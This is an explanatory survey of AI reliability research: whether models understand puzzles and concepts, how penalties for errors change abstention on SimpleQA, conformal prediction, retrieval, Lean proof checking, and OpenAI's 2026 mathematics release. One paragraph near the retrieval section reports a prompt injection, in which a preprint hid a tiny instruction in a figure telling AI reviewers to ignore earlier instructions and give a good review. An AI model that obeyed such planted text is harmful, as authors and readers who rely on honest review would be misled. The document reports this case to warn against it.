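*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) offers a more hopeful explanation of the poor average, arguing that experiments often give people little opportunity to learn and so adapt how they work with the AI. A volunteer who judges 50 images in half an hour and never sees the answers cannot learn when to ignore the program, as a radiologist might after finding out every week which of its warnings were correct. If this is right, the meta-analysis underestimates what experienced teams can do, but testing that would require longer experiments with feedback.

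### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some critics accept that machines can match people's scores but doubt that they understand the answers. Whether they do makes no difference to accuracy on a fixed kind of question, but it matters when the questions change. The program that recognises cows by the grass around them, for example, can fail when a cow is standing somewhere else.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) evaluated three reasoning models from 2025 on 480 puzzles from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC-AGI. Each puzzle tests a basic concept, such as "inside and outside". The models had to produce the final grid and state the rule behind it in words. The researchers sorted the rules into those the puzzle's designers had intended, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those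 that were wrong.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received each colour as an arbitrary number. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This rule fits the examples and happened to give the right answer, but it would fail if the colours had different numbers.

OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles in this form when it could run code, and people solved 73%. About 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The model seemed slightly better than people by accuracy alone, but it had understood fewer of the puzzles when judged by its rules as well.

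The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct answers. If all of these were unintended or wrong, the human share would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. People also saw pictures rather than numbers, so they could not be misled by colour codes. Beger and colleagues accept that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they saw numbers, but nobody has tested this.

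A model may not have used the rule it stated, but its grid matched that rule in over 90% of the cases the team examined. When the puzzles used pictures instead of numbers, o3's accuracy dropped to 29.2%, yet it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them. It often grasped the idea but failed to draw the right grid, so its score underestimated its understanding, the opposite of the result with numbers.

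*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,600 new puzzles of this type, each with ten test grids, so that a solver with an unreliable rule would be likely to fail on at least one. Of the models tested, the downloadable Qwen3.5-27B had the highest accuracy, at 63.5%. Every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24% of the puzzles. A person who knew the rule but made a mistake on one grid in twenty would solve all ten about 60% of the time (0.95<sup>10</sup>). A model with a 63.5% chance of solving each grid, regardless of the puzzle, would solve all ten only about 1% of the time. The results suggest that such models have a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others.

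The team also examined the numbers that the models compute internally for each puzzle. Puzzles that require the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, produced similar patterns even when their rules were otherwise very different. This is evidence that the models do more than match surface details, although the patterns followed the operations more closely than the spatial concepts the puzzles were meant to test.

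### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people usually misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions are enough to find the mistake. If a model can misunderstand haikus in ways no person would, it may pass the exam and still be unable to write a haiku. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

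Researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to recognise examples, produce new ones and edit texts to fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, then supplied words that did not rhyme, though it recognised this when asked.

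The paper gives average failure rates of 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The first figure is on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, so the models were wrong about 28% of the time. A post on the LessWrong forum, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, calls this scaling confusing and halves all three figures. But the note to the paper's table mentions scaling only for the recognition task, so the failure rate on the other two was probably 40%, not 20%.

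The post's main objection is that the study included no people. Students often memorise a definition for an exam and cannot apply it, and many people can write a rhyme but not define one. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of model failures that they say no person who understood the concept would make. That is plausible for the rhymes, but examples cannot show how often people fail at the whole set of tasks. Even so, the post expresses doubt that people would fail as often as the models did.

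The models in the study are now old, and even among them, some contradicted themselves far less than others. The team asked each model for an example of a concept and later asked it, in a separate conversation, whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted in about 32% of cases, compared with about 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini. But o3-mini did no better than average on another test, in which models graded their own answers to related questions.

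Newer models still have some trouble with definitions. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models whether altered definitions of technical terms were correct. Standby redundancy means that a spare part takes over when the primary part fails. One altered version left out which part has to fail. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 both accepted it when they reasoned before answering, because they filled the gap with the obvious meaning, while models that answered without reasoning detected the omission.

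A careful human reader might well make the same mistake, and the paper concedes that people would also find some of its alterations hard to spot. A reader has to know what the term means to fill an obvious gap, so this mistake is poor evidence of imitation without understanding. It is still a mistake if the task is to check a contract or a safety standard, where the exact wording matters.

### Which questions people and machines get wrong

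Models and people find only some of the same questions difficult, which suggests they may not understand questions in the same way. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which used 200 Dutch word puzzles, each answered by three people, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people had missed. Models can also miss questions that most people answer correctly. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often answered "torch" to a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people correctly answered with "lantern".

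*CogGym* (2026) measured how closely models' judgements resemble people's in psychology experiments. For 15 experiments, the researchers recruited a new group of people for comparison. On average, the new group's mean answers accounted for 84% of the variation in the original group's, while those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 62%. The models tended to be too confident where people's answers were more graded. Gemini is therefore a somewhat poor imitation of people, but not necessarily a less accurate reasoner, since people's shared judgements can be wrong.

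People and AI models can make similar kinds of mistakes even if their error rates differ. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorted the errors that people and reasoning models made on 56 tasks and found similar kinds in similar proportions, though the order of the tasks or examples affected the models less than it affected people.

For anyone who relies on a model, which questions it fails may matter more than how many. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested people and AI agents with similar overall accuracy on 500 questions about collections of documents. The people and one agent differed on 107 questions, so they were both right or both wrong on about 79%. Most of that agreement could be expected by chance, since two unrelated test-takers who were each right 83% of the time, as the people were, would agree on about 72%. Cohen's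 kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0 for unrelated results and 1 for identical ones. It was only 0.06 to 0.24 between the people and the agents.

People missed 86 of the questions, and most models solved 24 of those. Tiredness and overlooked negations seem to have caused some of the human errors, while the agents' errors were often failures to find the right document. A person who checks an agent's work could therefore catch many errors that a second, similar agent would repeat. But the person cannot choose which answers to check by how difficult the questions look, because the agent may fail on one that seems easy.

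## Trials of abstention and checking

People who check an AI system's work miss some of its errors, so developers also try to make systems withhold doubtful answers. Suppose a system is right on 99% of 800 easy questions and 50% of 200 hard ones. If it answers all 1,000, it makes 108 errors (8 + 100). If it declines the hard ones, it makes 8 errors, and its coverage, the share of questions it answers, falls to 80%.

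Abstaining on the hard questions loses 100 correct answers, because the system would have got half of them right. The benefit depends on whether the system's confidence separates the hard questions from the easy ones. The table compares four ways of using the same system.

| | Errors | Accuracy on answered questions | Accuracy on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 108 | 89.2% | 89.2% |
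| Decline the 200 hard questions | 8 | 99.0% | 79.2% |
| Decline 150 hard and 50 easy questions | 32.5 | 95.9% | 76.8% |
| Decline 200 questions at random | 86.4 | 89.2% | 71.4% |

Random refusals don't improve accuracy, since they remove right and wrong answers in the same proportion. Cutting errors from 8 to zero is much harder than cutting them from 108 to 8. If the system is equally confident about all 800 easy questions, it can avoid the last 8 errors only by declining all 800.

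### Why scoring rewards guessing

A benchmark that counts only right answers gives 892 points to the system that answers everything and 792 to the one that declines the hard questions. Kalai and colleagues prove that when errors and refusals both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that guessed 3,650 unknown birthdays would get about ten right and 3,640 wrong, and would still score higher than a model that declined them all.

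"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found only one, WildBench, that gives minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The models are instructed to give 3 or 4 points to a reply that does not help solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations. A reply of "I don't know" may therefore score lower than one that contains a hallucination.

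The remedy is to subtract points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns nothing and an error costs 3. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

points from giving it. This is above zero only if *p* is more than 3/4, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. For a penalty of *L* points the threshold is *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, the system that answers all 1,000 questions scores 892 − 324 = 568, and the one that declines the hard questions scores 792 − 24 = 768.

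Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Anthropic had already reported a "net score" for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts a point for each error, but that fixed penalty suits only users who want an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong.

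### Two answers to 4,326 questions

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple form of abstention on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA. Each of four models answered every question twice. The same model then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If so, the system returned the first answer; otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

The table shows the results when the questions mentioned no penalty. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from rounded published scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

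| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% |
| with the check | 61% | 9% | 30% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 53% |
| with the check | 42% | 14% | 44% | 75% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| with the check | 36% | 15% | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 55% |
| with the check | 34% | 20% | 46% | 63% |

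The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by about 30 percentage points, to 14% of questions, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Most users would consider that a good exchange, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would show only the decline. The check doesn't catch a mistake that the model makes twice, and voting also fails when errors are repeated.

The team then stated the scoring rule in each question. With a penalty of 1 for errors, this alone raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question, and adding the check raised it to 0.30. The check also improved every model's score when errors carried no penalty. In that case the models had to answer, so the system picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

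The larger penalties showed that the models were seriously overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model was right on less than 75% of the questions it answered, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above 75%. The models generally abstained more as the penalties rose, but they still answered far too many questions.

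A rerun of the comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini gave more encouraging results on abstention. Without a stated penalty for errors, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions, wrong on 20.8% and declined the rest, while o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. The extra answers raised its share of correct answers by about 6 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by about 56. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer, so it had been fairly good at choosing which questions to decline.

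These error rates do not apply to ordinary chats, because OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that its older models tended to get wrong. The team also did not train any model under the new scoring. The experiment shows that stated penalties make a cautious technique look better on a leaderboard, which might encourage developers to adopt it, but it does not show that hallucinations would then become rarer. Three of the four researchers work or worked for OpenAI, and blaming the tests is convenient for a company that sells the models. But anyone can repeat the experiment, because the code is public and the original run cost about $2,800.

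Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a penalty for errors. Someone asking about a drug dose does not say that an error is nine times as bad as no answer, so the model must infer the stakes from the question.

### Conformal prediction

A model's stated confidence can be wrong, as the negative scores show. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, can turn even poor confidence scores into a guaranteed error rate. It gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a probability of 90%, the procedure could be as follows:

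1. Collect 999 cases with known answers that played no part in the system's training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to the right answer.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 900th. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose score is at most 0.7, which means every answer with a probability of at least 30%.

If the system gives a photograph a 60% chance of showing a cow, 35% a camel and 5% a horse, the set is "cow or camel".

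The guarantee comes from counting. If the new case is of the same kind as the 999 old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds however the system produces its probabilities, so even a poor system satisfies the guarantee, but its sets are larger and less useful.

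A developer could let the system answer only when the set contains a single answer, but the 90% applies to all cases together and may not hold for this group. If 800 of 1,000 new cases produce a single answer, all 100 misses expected overall could fall among those 800, for an error rate of 12.5%.

A chatbot's possible answers are too numerous to list, so researchers have adapted the method to decide when the chatbot should abstain. In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues did this by having a model compare several of its answers to the same question. In a simple version of the underlying calculation, a developer who wants wrong answers to at most 2% of questions runs the chatbot on 999 old questions and raises the confidence required to answer until at most 19 answers are wrong. Allowing for one more error on the new question gives (19 + 1)/1,000 = 2%. The 2% limit is a share of all questions,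 including those the chatbot declines, so a chatbot that declines every question also meets it.

The method cannot guarantee that a set contains the right answer every time unless the set includes every possible answer. With 999 scores, the developer would need the 1,000th lowest, which does not exist. More old cases allow a smaller permitted error rate, but it can never be zero.

It also fails when new cases do not resemble the old ones. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. With four easy cases for every hard one, the average is the promised 90%. If hard cases become half of the total, the average falls to 82.5%, and nothing in the sets shows the drop. Some versions of the method adjust as errors are found, but they need the correct answers soon after each prediction, so a hospital that learns a patient's true diagnosis two years later cannot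 adjust in time.

### Looking up the answer

Abstention prevents some false answers but does not supply correct ones. Retrieval can supply correct answers by searching a collection of documents or the web and adding the passages it finds to the model's input. OpenAI reports that some models get nearly 100% on SimpleQA, far above the 71% of the best model in the abstention experiment. Web search probably explains much of the difference, since the answers to its questions are published facts.

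A model that uses retrieval can still be wrong in several ways. Suppose a search finds a passage with the answer for 95% of questions, and the model reads 98% of those passages correctly. It then answers 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1% of questions correctly. A careful model can abstain on the 5% with no useful passage. The remaining 1.9% are misreadings, which are harder to notice because the model can cite a real document for each false answer. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested still hallucinated despite using retrieval.

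Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* summarises an audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The audit found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Searching a catalogue for each title would have exposed most of these references, so many writers evidently skip this check.

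People can also plant text in documents to mislead a model. Retraction Watch describes a preprint with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph, for any AI reviewer to ignore its earlier instructions and give a good review. A system that retrieves text from strangers has to treat such instructions as content rather than follow them.

### Machine-checked proofs

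Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a complete proof contains everything needed to verify it. In the proof language Lean, the author writes both the theorem and the proof in formal notation. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier results, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether the proof came from a careful mathematician or from a language model that guessed a thousand times. Following the steps of a given proof is a finite task, so a program can do it even though Turing's theorem implies that no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists.

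A developer can connect a language model to Lean and have the system say "I don't know" unless Lean's kernel accepts a proof within a time limit. Bastounis and colleagues showed that such a system never needs to give a wrong answer. However, it answers fewer questions, because it may not find a proof in time and most questions outside mathematics have no formal proof.

Once Lean's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. Few claims are as certain. The kernel or the computer could still have a fault, but other programs can recheck the proof. An author can also leave a gap or add an assumption, so readers should have Lean list everything the proof relies on.

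A more common danger is that the formal statement does not mean what its author intended. Lean's basic whole numbers start at zero, and subtraction returns zero whenever the result would be negative, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose a conjecture claims that a quantity *f*(*n*) is always at least as large as another quantity *g*(*n*), and someone enters it as

*f*(*n*) − *g*(*n*) ≥ 0.

With these numbers, the formal statement is true for any *f* and *g*, even if *f*(*n*) is 3 and *g*(*n*) is 5. A model could prove it in one line and the kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the conjecture would still be open.

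Contradictory conditions have a similar effect. Any claim about "every number above 10 and below 5" is true, because there are no such numbers. In research mathematics, such a contradiction may be spread over dozens of definitions, which makes it much harder to see. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement and its definitions match the original question, so an expert has to. This usually takes far less work than checking a long proof.

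### OpenAI's October 2026 release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results and written largely by an unreleased model. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the company said the results were at different stages of verification and warned that some of those without a Lean proof could contain errors.

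The warning proved correct within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reports. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) relays a Scientific American report that credits experts.

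The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. This is a poor estimate of the true error rate, because a day was far too short for anyone to read most of the others, and not every revision concerned a faulty proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Lean can catch a sign error, because a step with the wrong sign does not follow from the one before. But only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven of interest, and said that only one had a formal check.

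Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. That would have been a form of abstention, covering about 42% of the main results until more formal proofs were ready. OpenAI had met this standard of verification with a smaller release in August. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi, quotes the company as saying that the model had formalised all ten arguments in Lean.

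Formally checking a proof can take much less time than finding it. For its claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September, OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to develop the argument, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Other results may take longer to check, particularly in fields whose basic definitions nobody has yet written in Lean.

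Without a formal proof, someone has to check the manuscript by reading it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems says that this is error-prone even for people, and that AI systems are too unreliable to do it for advanced mathematics. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports asking GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, which the model called "a serious hallucination". That reply alone doesn't show whether the mistake is in the manuscript or in the model's verdict.

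The release also cannot show how often the model solves the problems it attempts. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too, which would show what share of the problems the model solved and how often it produced a convincing but false proof instead of giving up.

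### A survey of researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers about such problems for a report on the future of the field. A panel of 24 researchers prepared the report, and one of its 17 chapters covers factuality and trustworthiness (AIhub, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research.

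News coverage at the time reported that about 60% of respondents doubted that problems of factuality or trustworthiness would soon be solved. That wording leaves "soon" and "solved" undefined. Someone who expects chatbots to keep inventing court cases for decades could agree with the statement, and so could someone who expects errors to become very rare but never disappear. Trustworthiness is also broader than factual accuracy, so a respondent might have been optimistic about one and not the other.

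The 60% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 36% of them, or about 171 people, answered the questions for another chapter, *AI Perception vs. Reality*. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. People who worry about factual errors may have been more likely to choose the topic.

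The respondents also answered before any of the four models in the abstention experiment were released. In July 2026, AIhub published *AAAI presidential panel* (2026), a panel discussion of the factuality chapter, but the views of a few researchers cannot show whether the wider group has changed its mind.
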